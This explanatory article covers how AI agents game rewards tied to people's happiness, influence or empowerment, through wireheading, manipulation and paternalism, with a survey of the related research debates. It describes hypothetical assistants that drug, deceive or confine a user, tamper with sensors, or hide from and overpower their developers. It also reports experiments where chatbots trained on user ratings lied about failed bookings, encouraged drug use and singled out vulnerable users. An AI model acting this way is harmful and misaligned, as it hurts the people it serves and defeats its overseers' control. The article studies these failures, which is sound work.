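# Gaming of prosocial rewards: manipulation, paternalism and the wireheading of others

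## Rewards that depend on another person

A prosocial reward is a numerical score, built into an artificial agent, that depends on the state or behaviour of someone else. Designers use such rewards to make machines behave helpfully without specifying every helpful act in advance. The score might rise when a person seems happy, when other agents change what they do in response to the machine, or when a person has more options. The machine can raise any of these scores by helping, but it can also do so by deceiving, confining or altering someone. Gaming a prosocial reward means raising the score in ways like these. The subject combines machine learning, where the rewards are used, with much older arguments in ethics about happiness and about who gets to decide what is good for a person.

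### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner, or agent, senses the situation it is in, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the agent one objective: the largest total reward over the long run. The immediate reward is a poor guide to that total, since a dull step now may open the way to a great deal later. Most agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. For a policy π and a situation s, the value is the expected sum

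V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps when the agent starts in s and follows π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In the *Introduction* to their book, the two authors compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how things are going.

Training makes actions that lead to reward more frequent. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward, which may not capture them. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ball contact is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the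 reward's purpose.

### Why reward anything besides the task

A chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss has an extrinsic reward, which comes from the task. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's own design computes, whatever the task; the usual example is curiosity about unfamiliar situations. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, warn that the two are hard to separate exactly, because in an animal every reward signal arises inside the body, including the signal for food. Many designers combine the two. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the common method as a weighted sum, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

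Rewarding something other than the goal itself can help an agent reach the goal, and an experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why. Their simulated creature lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The experimenters counted only the time steps on which it was not hungry and gave no credit for drinking, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. Performance depended a good deal on the size of this penalty and peaked at 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some functions made drinking so attractive that the creature stayed well watered but did badly at avoiding hunger.

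Prosocial rewards extend the same idea to dealings with others. One reason to use them is that artificial agents can fail to cooperate without them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied games in which agents gather apples from a limited supply. Each agent gains in the short run by being selfish, but all of them do better if they all cooperate, which ordinary reinforcement learners struggle to learn. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, similarly found that agents rewarded only for keeping their own simulated bodies in balance did not learn to help a partner, even when they could observe the partner's internal state directly. The agents learned to help once the partner's state affected their own.

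The other reason to make a reward depend on another person comes from machines that serve people. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Happiness* describes a ten-year-old girl who asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa suggested one it had found on the internet, which was to plug a charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. The system had no measure of how its suggestions would affect the person following them, and a reward that depended on the girl's wellbeing would have supplied one.

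### Happiness, influence and empowerment

The most direct prosocial reward depends on another person's happiness. No instrument can measure happiness directly from the brain in daily life, so the reward has to be based on something observable, such as a face, a tone of voice or a rating, or on a model's estimate. The AI Safety Book describes one such model, whose output an agent could use as its reward. Researchers trained it on human ratings of how pleasant written scenarios are. For a scenario in which a lever determines whether a runaway train kills three people or one, the model returned −4.6 for pulling the lever and −7.9 for leaving it alone.

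An influence reward is larger the more an agent's actions change what other agents do. In the version by Jaques and colleagues, the agent measures this change by comparing what another agent is likely to do now with what it would probably have done if the first agent had acted differently. The reward is intended to help agents coordinate by making them respond to one another, but it does not depend on whether the change benefits the other agent.

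Empowerment measures, in bits, how much someone's actions can determine their future situation. A person who can reliably bring about any of eight different situations has three bits of empowerment. Researchers first used it to motivate agents to increase their own empowerment, as in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). The prosocial version rewards an agent more when another person can do more. This is appealing because the agent needs to know only what the person is able to reach, not what they want.

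### The chain from action to reward

Between what the agent does and what it earns there are several steps, and they run in the same order for all of these rewards:

action → the person's situation → the person's inner state → a visible sign → a sensor or model → reward

Happiness fits the chain best. With influence, the inner change is in what the other agent is inclined to do, and the sign is the act itself. Empowerment depends mostly on the person's situation, which the agent's model has to estimate. The person's inner state still matters, because an option is no use to someone who does not know about it or is too frightened to take it.

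Suppose an elderly man lives alone with a home assistant that runs his telephone, door locks and pill dispenser. There is a camera in the kitchen. Every minute, a model scores his contentment from 0 to 1 based on his face and voice, and that score is the assistant's reward. The scores are low now because his knee hurts and he seldom sees his friends.

The assistant can help him by booking a physiotherapist and arranging a lift to his card club. His knee improves, he enjoys his evenings, he smiles over breakfast, and the model returns 0.9. Each step in this process works as its designer intended.

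It can also restrict him. The scores drop whenever he comes back from his brother's house, where the two of them argue, so the assistant stops putting the brother's calls through and keeps the front door locked on Sundays. The change in his situation really does make him calmer, and the scores accurately reflect that.

The assistant can also change how he feels directly, by putting a sedative in his tea or, with more difficulty, an electrode in his brain. His knee would be as bad as ever and the card club as far away, but he would feel fine. False reassurance has the same effect by changing his beliefs. If the hospital writes that a scan needs a second look and the assistant tells him that the scan was clear, he feels real relief because he believes something false.

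The assistant can go further and produce smiles that don't reflect how happy he is. It might time a joke for when the camera takes its reading, or teach him that the television stays on only while he smiles. It can also tamper with the sensor by feeding the model a recording from his last birthday, or bypass the model and write a 1 into the memory where the reward is stored.

The reward can be the same in all of these cases, so it does not distinguish them, even though their effects on the man differ enormously. Restriction and sedation are done to him, whereas the birthday recording does not affect him at all. He still has a bad knee, and the assistant has no further reason to attend to it.

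Steven Byrnes, who models human social instincts as reward functions, makes a similar point about people in *Social drives 1*. In his account, the pleasure a person takes in a friend's happiness depends on how the friend seems to be doing, which can differ from how the friend is actually doing. He also notes that a friend who can fake a feeling can use it to influence anyone who responds to it.

### Wireheading

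Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported the experiments behind the word "wireheading". James Olds set out to study a region of the rat's midbrain that governs sleep, but one electrode missed its target, as he recalled in a passage reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*. Olds put that rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it entered a particular corner, and the rat kept going back there. By rewarding each step in the right direction, he could lead it almost anywhere in the box. Later he starved the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the shock halfway down one of them. The rat ran to where it got the shock, stopped, and never went on to the food.

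The next step was to let the rat work the switch. In the test described in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary of the original paper, pressing a lever sent current to the electrode during the first three hours and did nothing during the next half hour. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed often while the current was on. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported up to 7,000 presses an hour at the most effective sites, compared with about 25 in the first hour for a pedal that did nothing. Well-fed rats also crossed a painfully electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated stronger shocks to their feet than hungry rats did for food.

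In a more lurid version that circulates widely and is repeated on AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. The 48-hour record that Olds published shows a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes farther forward slowed down as if they had had enough. All of these figures measure what a rat will work for. It is natural to infer that the current felt pleasant, but the figures don't measure that directly.

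Wireheading is producing a reward signal directly, without the events that the signal was meant to track. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this for machines. The agent's action leads to a state of the world s, and a judge gives s a verdict u(s), such as 1 for a won game of chess. The agent receives only the reward r = d(u(s)), where d is whatever lies between judge and agent. Normally d passes the verdict on unchanged, but if the agent has altered its own sensor, d returns 1 whatever happened in the game.

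*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. The football player that keeps tapping the ball exploits a flaw in what its sensors measure, but does not interfere with the sensors. Africa and Ting also produced a simple instance of wireheading by having small language models summarise news articles and grade their own summaries, with the grade as the reward. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, quality reached about 0.20.

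Those models wireheaded themselves. An agent with a prosocial reward can also wirehead somebody else, by directly producing in that person the signs or feelings of wellbeing that the agent is rewarded for. In the rat experiments, Olds was wireheading the rat while he held the button, and the rat was wireheading itself once it had the lever.

The difference affects what a designer has to protect. An assistant that feeds its camera a recording corrupts its own reward channel, and putting the camera out of its reach would prevent this. That wouldn't stop an assistant from sedating its owner, because its reward channel still works. The camera records accurately, the model scores correctly, and the man does feel content. In the notation of Everitt and Hutter, d passes everything on unchanged, and the problem is that u gives a drugged man the highest score. Some people would dispute that this is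 a problem, since pure hedonists, as AISafety.info notes, hold that only pleasure and pain matter. Most people recoil at the idea. One reason, according to the AI Safety Book, is that the freedom to shape one's own life is plausibly part of living well.

### Manipulation, deception and paternalism

Everyday language has words for most of what the assistant might do to its owner, and they overlap enough to cause confusion.

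Manipulation means changing a person's beliefs, feelings or choices by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. It does not require lying. If the man is thinking of moving in with his son, and the assistant brings up photographs of his late wife in the old kitchen each time he mentions the move, the assistant is manipulating him even though every photograph is authentic.

Deception means causing a person to hold a false belief in order to get a result. The invented all-clear from the hospital is deception. It would still be deception if the assistant had misled him using only true sentences, because the definition depends on what he ends up believing and why the assistant led him to believe it.

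Paternalism means overriding or restricting a person's choices for that person's supposed good. It can be done openly. An assistant that announces "I have locked the whisky away because of your liver" deceives nobody and exploits no weakness, but it has still made the decision for the drinker. With a machine, the "supposed good" is whatever its designer chose to measure, so locking the door on Sundays to raise a contentment score counts as paternalism.

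A single act can fall under several of these headings. Falsely telling him that the car has broken down so that he won't drive at night is deception for a paternalistic purpose. Slipping a sedative into his tea bypasses his judgement, relies on his belief that it is only tea, and overrides whatever he would have chosen. The birthday recording does none of these things to him, although it does deceive whoever reads the scores. An assistant that tells him plainly that his knee will get worse without the exercises, and then leaves the decision to him, may well change what he does without manipulating, deceiving or overriding him.

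## Rewards for someone's happiness, and the argument that they favour altering the person

An assistant rewarded for an old man's contentment could get his knee treated, or it could put a sedative in his tea. Since 2001, researchers have disagreed about which of these a very capable machine would do. The pessimists argue that a reward for happiness favours altering the person, and favours it more strongly as the machine becomes more capable.

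### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The reward depends on signs of happiness, not on happiness itself.
2. As the agent becomes abler, it can produce those signs in more ways.
3. Some of the new ways cost less than helping, or have a stronger effect on the signs.
4. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore switch to them.

Few people would dispute the first half of this. A machine that can order from a pharmacy has options that a machine which can only talk lacks. New options never lower the best score within reach. If A is the set of things the agent could do before, A′ is the larger set it can do now, and R(a) is the reward for action a, then

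max R(a) over A′ ≥ max R(a) over A.

The man himself has no such guarantee, because the action that now scores highest might leave him better or worse off than the action that scored highest before.

The claim that shortcuts are easier or more powerful is the one that needs evidence. In its favour, help has to change the man's situation, then his feelings, then his face, and it can fail at any step. The physiotherapist may be useless, or the card club may have closed. A sedative acts near the end of this chain. Olds's starved rat, which passed up food for electric current, suggests that direct stimulation can also motivate more strongly than a natural reward. On the other hand, a more capable machine also gets better at helping, and a brilliant one might cure the knee outright. So the argument requires shortcuts to overtake real help at some point. That is plausible because help has a limit.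 Even with two good knees and plenty of friends, a man still has bad days that the camera will record.

The final step assumes that the agent looks for whatever scores highest, rather than continuing the habits that earned reward during training. Part of the most recent disagreement is about this assumption.

These arguments all concern future agents. Nobody in the debate has reported a machine drugging or rewiring someone for a reward, but language models trained on people's reactions have learned to exploit those reactions in milder ways.

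### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the assistant has three possible actions. Each action's score is the rise in the contentment signal minus the time and money the assistant spends on it. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Rise in signal | Cost | Score | Visible distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help: physiotherapy and the card club | 30 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| Reassure him falsely about his scan | 15 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
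| Make him take a sedative | 50 | 5 | 45 | 20 |

While the assistant has no access to drugs, helping scores highest, by 18 to 14, and its designer has good reason to be satisfied. Once the assistant gets a pharmacy account, sedation becomes the highest-scoring option, at 45.

The designer sees the man struggling and adds a penalty of w points for each unit of visible distress. Helping also causes some distress, because the exercises hurt, so the scores become 18 − 5w for helping, 14 − w for the lie and 45 − 20w for forced sedation. With w = 2 they are 8, 12 and 5, so the penalty has stopped the sedation, but the lie now scores highest.

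Helping, the honest option, never scores highest at any value of w, because forced sedation beats it whenever w is below 1.8 and the lie beats it whenever w is above 1. The problem gets worse if the assistant can slip the drug into his tea. If doing so takes 2 more points off the score but causes no visible distress, it scores 43 however large the penalty is.

The result depends on the numbers chosen, and if the sedative raised the signal by 20 instead of 50, helping would score higher even without the penalty. The calculation doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is, but it does show two weaknesses of the penalty. An agent can avoid it by suppressing the distress or hiding its cause, and the penalty also applies to honest help, which often hurts.

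### Smiling faces

The debate began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as innate emotional values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard preferred this to giving machines laws. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), he said that laws wouldn't work and compared them to the fixed rules of an old-fashioned expert system.

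Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, was soon arguing with Hibbard on an internet mailing list. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Hibbard (2002) was still defending the word "machine", which Yudkowsky thought wrong for something millions of times smarter than a human. By the following May they were arguing about the proposed reward itself. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the reward, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. A weak AI's good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of how a more powerful one would behave.

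The famous version of this argument comes from a book chapter by Yudkowsky (circulated in draft in 2006, published in 2008), which asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a powerful enough AI might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this drama and objected that the story requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He added that engineers can train even a simple network to tell them apart.

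The way Hibbard's own design divides the work weakens his complaint. The part that recognises happiness is a simple machine, built first and then fixed in place, and the part that might control the galaxy comes later. The later part could distinguish a smiley face from a person and still earn its reward from a recogniser that can't. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hibbard's reply that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a hard-wired recogniser that is good enough.

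A recogniser may learn to exclude molecular smiley faces, but Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that even a million training examples do not guarantee this if none of them is a molecular smiley face, because the simplest rule that fits all the examples may include one. He also pointed out that a recogniser that excluded every fake would still reward the AI for turning all available matter into smiling human faces. Such a recogniser would also reward the AI for drugging people to make them smile, because those would be real smiles on real faces.

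Hibbard needed a better account of happiness to deal with the drug, and in a later exchange he distinguished drug-induced ecstasy from what psychologists call eudaimonic happiness, which comes from living well. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* he argued that pessimism about teaching human values to machines is overdone, because people who are close for a long time become good at learning each other's values, and much more intelligent machines can reasonably be expected to do the same. This is a reasonable point about what a machine could learn, but it does not explain how to make the reward depend on what the machine has learned, when the original plan was to fix the reward beforehand.

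### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to the general problem of satisfying a goal's stated criteria in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. When its programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they ask it to make us happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

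Others told similar stories at the time. The psychologist Gary Marcus had written in the *New Yorker* in 2012 about a computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined one that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

None of these stories is evidence that the events would happen, but Bostrom's series shows why repairs are hard to finish. Each repair rules out a method that somebody has thought of, and the machine moves to the next one. The penalty for distress in the calculation above had the same result.

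### Does knowing better help?

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that all such stories are incoherent. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by keeping everyone in bottles, so Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing. He argues that a machine that intelligent would surely know that nobody meant this.

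Loosemore's fuller argument is that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Yet when the programmers in these stories object that the dopamine drip results from a design mistake, the machine has to reply that it doesn't care. Behind this reply is an assumption Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it suspect its own reasoning. A machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it weren't contains a contradiction, and he expected such a machine to notice this and redesign itself.

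Loosemore also discussed a safeguard in which checking code compares what the machine is about to do with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this safeguard and warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire the programmers. Loosemore thought this made no sense, since a machine that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anybody. He has a point, because "ask first" restricts the order in which things happen, and Yudkowsky's example replaces that restriction with a quantity to maximise. But a plain reward for happiness contains no such restriction, so somebody would have to add one and get it right.

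Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, had already answered an earlier essay of Loosemore's in 2013. He argued that a superintelligence could understand our values better than we do, as part of its picture of the world, without having them as its goal. Its goal comes from what programmers wrote at the start, when neither they nor their early system understood human values well, and they cannot go back and ask the finished superintelligence how they should have written it. Bostrom makes the same point about his own examples, in which the AI may realise that its programmers meant something else but has no further interest in what they meant, because its goal is to make people happy.

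Loosemore objected that this missed his argument, which was that a machine so confused about human happiness would be confused about other things too, and so would be unlikely to outwit the people trying to unplug it. He said he had never claimed that a machine which understands kindness will be kind.

A commenter in the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identified the disagreement more precisely than either of them. A machine can accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong and still never doubt its goal. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match, as closely as possible, a state extracted from training data. She can doubt whether a particular drip will achieve this. But if her programmers tell her that brain chemistry isn't happiness, she can agree and carry on, because her goal is defined in terms of brain chemistry.

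For agents that learn from reward, this seems right. The home assistant receives 0.4 or 0.9, and that number isn't a claim that it could find to be mistaken. Loosemore's argument is stronger for a machine whose goal really is to do what a speaker meant, since the drip would be a mistake by that standard. He favoured designs in which many weak constraints, rather than a single quantity, determine what the machine does, and he gave people, then numbering about seven billion, as existing examples of roughly this kind of intelligence. This is a case for building something other than a happiness maximiser.

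### Rewards that the user can adjust

The argument resumed in 2025 among more eminent researchers. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience.

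Silver and Sutton argue that agents need a different sort of reward for that. Developers often train language models on the judgements of experts who decide whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, someone eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. The possible signals they list include heart rate, exam results, income, likes, and pleasure and pain.

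No single signal covers everything a user might ask for, so they suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports gradually change how the network selects and combines the signals. The upper level of this system adjusts the reward function to increase the user's satisfaction, and the lower level trains the agent on that reward function.

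Silver discussed the risks on Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. The host, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise her resting heart rate could reduce it to zero. Silver replied that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human wellbeing would use people's signals of distress and happiness as feedback, and would switch to a different combination of rewards once its behaviour began to upset them. He said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

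### The treadmill and the paint shaker

Byrnes (2025) replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with the forecast about learning from experience, but thinks the plan for the rewards would produce an agent that cares about nobody and cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits it.

An agent asked to help a user get fitter, and rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, could score very well by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death and preventing them from switching the agent off. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could instead take the tracker away and attach it to a paint shaker. Drugging the user might count as sleep. If a user wants to learn Spanish, the agent could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. If the reward includes signals of distress and happiness, the agent can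 force people to give the right signals, or modify people so that they give them.

The paint shaker only corrupts the measurement, like the birthday recording. The endless treadmill is more like the sedative, because every sensor works properly and the user's heart really is getting stronger.

Byrnes then takes up the two-level design. The chapter describes it only briefly, so he has to guess at the details, and he imagines a reward of the form

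r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each x is a measurement such as body mass index or company profits, and a small learning system sets the weights w in response to two buttons marked "good" and "bad". His objection is that every choice of weights gives a reward which a powerful agent could maximise in some dangerous way. He calls the whole range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". A sophisticated method of choosing among them is no use if all of them are bad.

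This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the user's feedback changes the weights. Someone on a forced treadmill would press "bad" at the first opportunity, and the reward for steps would fall. One commenter argued that human feedback simply fixes these examples. Byrnes addresses this objection in a footnote and in the comments. If feedback ultimately determines the reward, the agent gains by controlling the feedback, which it can do by coercing or altering the person who gives it. The outcome depends on whether the user can press the button before the agent does this.

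Byrnes grants that the user will win for a long time. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, and change the reward. He expects this to keep working and to produce impressive and profitable machines. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to get around its developers' interventions, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2003, that the design will appear to work until the machine is strong enough. Byrnes concedes that rewarding only the next hour's fitness would reduce the incentive to take control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

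Another commenter doubted that developers would ever get that far. If agents game every reward, the commenter argued, they will hand in papers that look good and code that doesn't run, and progress will stall until somebody solves the problem. Byrnes answered that people can withhold the reward until they are sure of the result. Someone who wants a profitable company, for example, can wait until the money is in the bank before pressing the button. He argued that this is enough to train a very capable agent, and that it would work until the agent could seize the button. If he is right, commercial pressure will fix only the kinds of gaming that lose money.

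A third commenter, setting out what a defender of Silver might say, treated alignment as a normal engineering problem that researchers can work on step by step before machines become able to do irreversible harm. Byrnes thinks a solution quite possibly exists and hopes to find clues in human social instincts, but he objects to assuming that there is a workable one.

Sutton replied to him on X within a day or so. He argues more broadly that people are projecting their fears onto the machines. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked why anyone feels threatened by AIs when "They don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that the chapter's own claims are about agents that don't exist yet, and are based on the algorithms that will run them, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way. That September, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton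 attributed public fear partly to the politicisation of AI and recommended "decentralized cooperation" as more robust than a common purpose. This view concerns how people and machines might live together, and doesn't specify what reward the fitness agent should receive.

### Would the agent pursue the reward so closely?

All these scenarios assume that the agent finds the high-scoring action and takes it. The commenter who thought that feedback would fix the treadmill also questioned this assumption. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its value function, which is an estimate and can be wrong. Early in training the agent is too weak to force anyone to give good feedback, and clumsy attempts would earn it bad feedback, so it may never learn to value coercion. The commenter thought it more likely that the agent would learn some complicated stand-in for the reward, which would then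 go wrong in strange ways in unfamiliar situations. That failure would be harder to foresee by studying the reward than coercion would.

Byrnes thinks this underrates good learners. A chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but it still discovers the occasional brilliant queen sacrifice. Nobody watching humans 100,000 years ago would have predicted ice cream, video games or fentanyl, yet people invented them all because they strongly trigger rewards that the human brain already had. And if an agent that keeps learning overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a disappointing reward and revises its estimate.

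He allows two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, so the correction comes too late. An agent may also avoid an action so consistently that it never finds out how rewarding it is. Many people, for example, expect that heroin would feel wonderful but avoid it because they don't want to become addicts.

The home assistant could be in the same position. If its value function assigns a very low value to sedating the man, it may never do so, and the 45 points will have no effect on its behaviour. But if his doctor prescribes a sedative after an operation and the assistant brings it to him as instructed, the contentment score will jump, and the assistant will raise its estimate of the value of sedatives.

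## Language models trained on people's reactions

Language models trained to win people's approval have learned to use flattery, false reassurance and bad advice. These shortcuts are milder than sedating someone, which a chatbot can't do because it can only produce text.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which is to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and to use its output as the reward. This rewards approval, whereas a reward for happiness depends on how someone feels or seems to feel, and a reward for engagement depends on how long they stay or how often they return. Approval, happiness and engagement do not always rise together. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to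 advice that makes them miserable, or may talk to a chatbot all night because they were already unhappy.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "social reward hacking", which covers all three. It means an AI's use of social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, in a way that earns short-term reward but harms the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Their examples of short-term reward are longer conversations, more personal disclosure and higher ratings. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then nobody is on guard. The definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing how a person fares in the long run, and none of the experiments below followed anyone for that long.

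### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on ratings from its own users instead of paid annotators. Companies have good reason to do this, because the ratings are free and satisfied users come back. The researchers used simulated users because running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

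A second language model played the user. It read each reply from the user's point of view and rated it from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability p that the model gave to each:

r = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10).

This method rewards the chatbot for winning approval. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, as a stand-in for real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

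The conversations were of four kinds, with about 128,000 different openings. In "therapy-talk", someone with a destructive habit wants encouragement to continue. In "booking-assistance", the chatbot tries to make a reservation and gets an error message that the user can't see. In "action-advice", the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, may then do it, and reports back. In "political-questions", the user asks for an opinion in a way that reveals their own.

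The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. It behaved acceptably almost everywhere at first, apart from some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, while the users became more satisfied:

| Setting | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
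| Therapy-talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide the failed booking |
| Action-advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | To play down the harm |
| Political-questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree with extreme views |

The transcripts are worse than the table suggests. The chatbot told a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It assured a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't matter. When a pharmacist considered stealing medication to pay for lottery tickets, it praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

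In the booking conversations, the chatbot lied outright. It told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary when the reservation system was down. The couple rated the conversation before they could have gone to the restaurant, so the chatbot was rewarded before anyone could discover the lie.

These users lacked a protection against manipulation that one of Byrnes's commenters described: clumsy attempts at coercion may earn an agent bad feedback. Williams and colleagues think KTO amplified slight differences among the chatbot's early, harmless replies. Slightly more indulgent replies earned slightly more reward, and each round of training built on the last, so the chatbot didn't need to stumble on a fully formed manipulative strategy.

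The simulation made the shortcuts unusually attractive. Every booking failed, and every user who took the harmful action enjoyed it. The therapy-talk users gave good ratings only to replies that supported what they already wanted to do. So the results can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot trained on real ratings would behave like this, but they do show that safety training is a weak defence once harmful replies earn better ratings. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, learned similar behaviour.

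### When only a few users are exploitable

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with their anger don't want to be encouraged to shout more. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a population in which most users gave better ratings for honest help and only some rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot could see notes about each user's character.

Even when only 2% of the users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and kept its harmful advice for them. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had the same history of shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife, and sent the same message. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot helped him look for its causes. When they described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that he should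 yell more often and that his wife should be more submissive.

A developer watching the average rating would hardly have noticed this. Exploitable users' mean rating rose from 4.3 for the original chatbot to 6.5 for the retrained one, while everyone else's rose from 6.79 to 7.14. If 2% of users are exploitable, the overall average rises modestly, by about 0.39 points, of which only 0.04 comes from exploitable users and the rest from people whom the chatbot treated well.

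Whether manipulation raises a chatbot's score depends heavily on whether it can tell exploitable users from ordinary ones. A chatbot trained only on exploitable users scored 8.6 with them but 1.4 with ordinary users, compared with the original model's 6.8 with ordinary users. On these figures, a chatbot that can't distinguish the two groups gains by encouraging everyone only if more than about 55% of its users are exploitable. If it can distinguish them, it can gain by encouraging only the exploitable users, however few there are.

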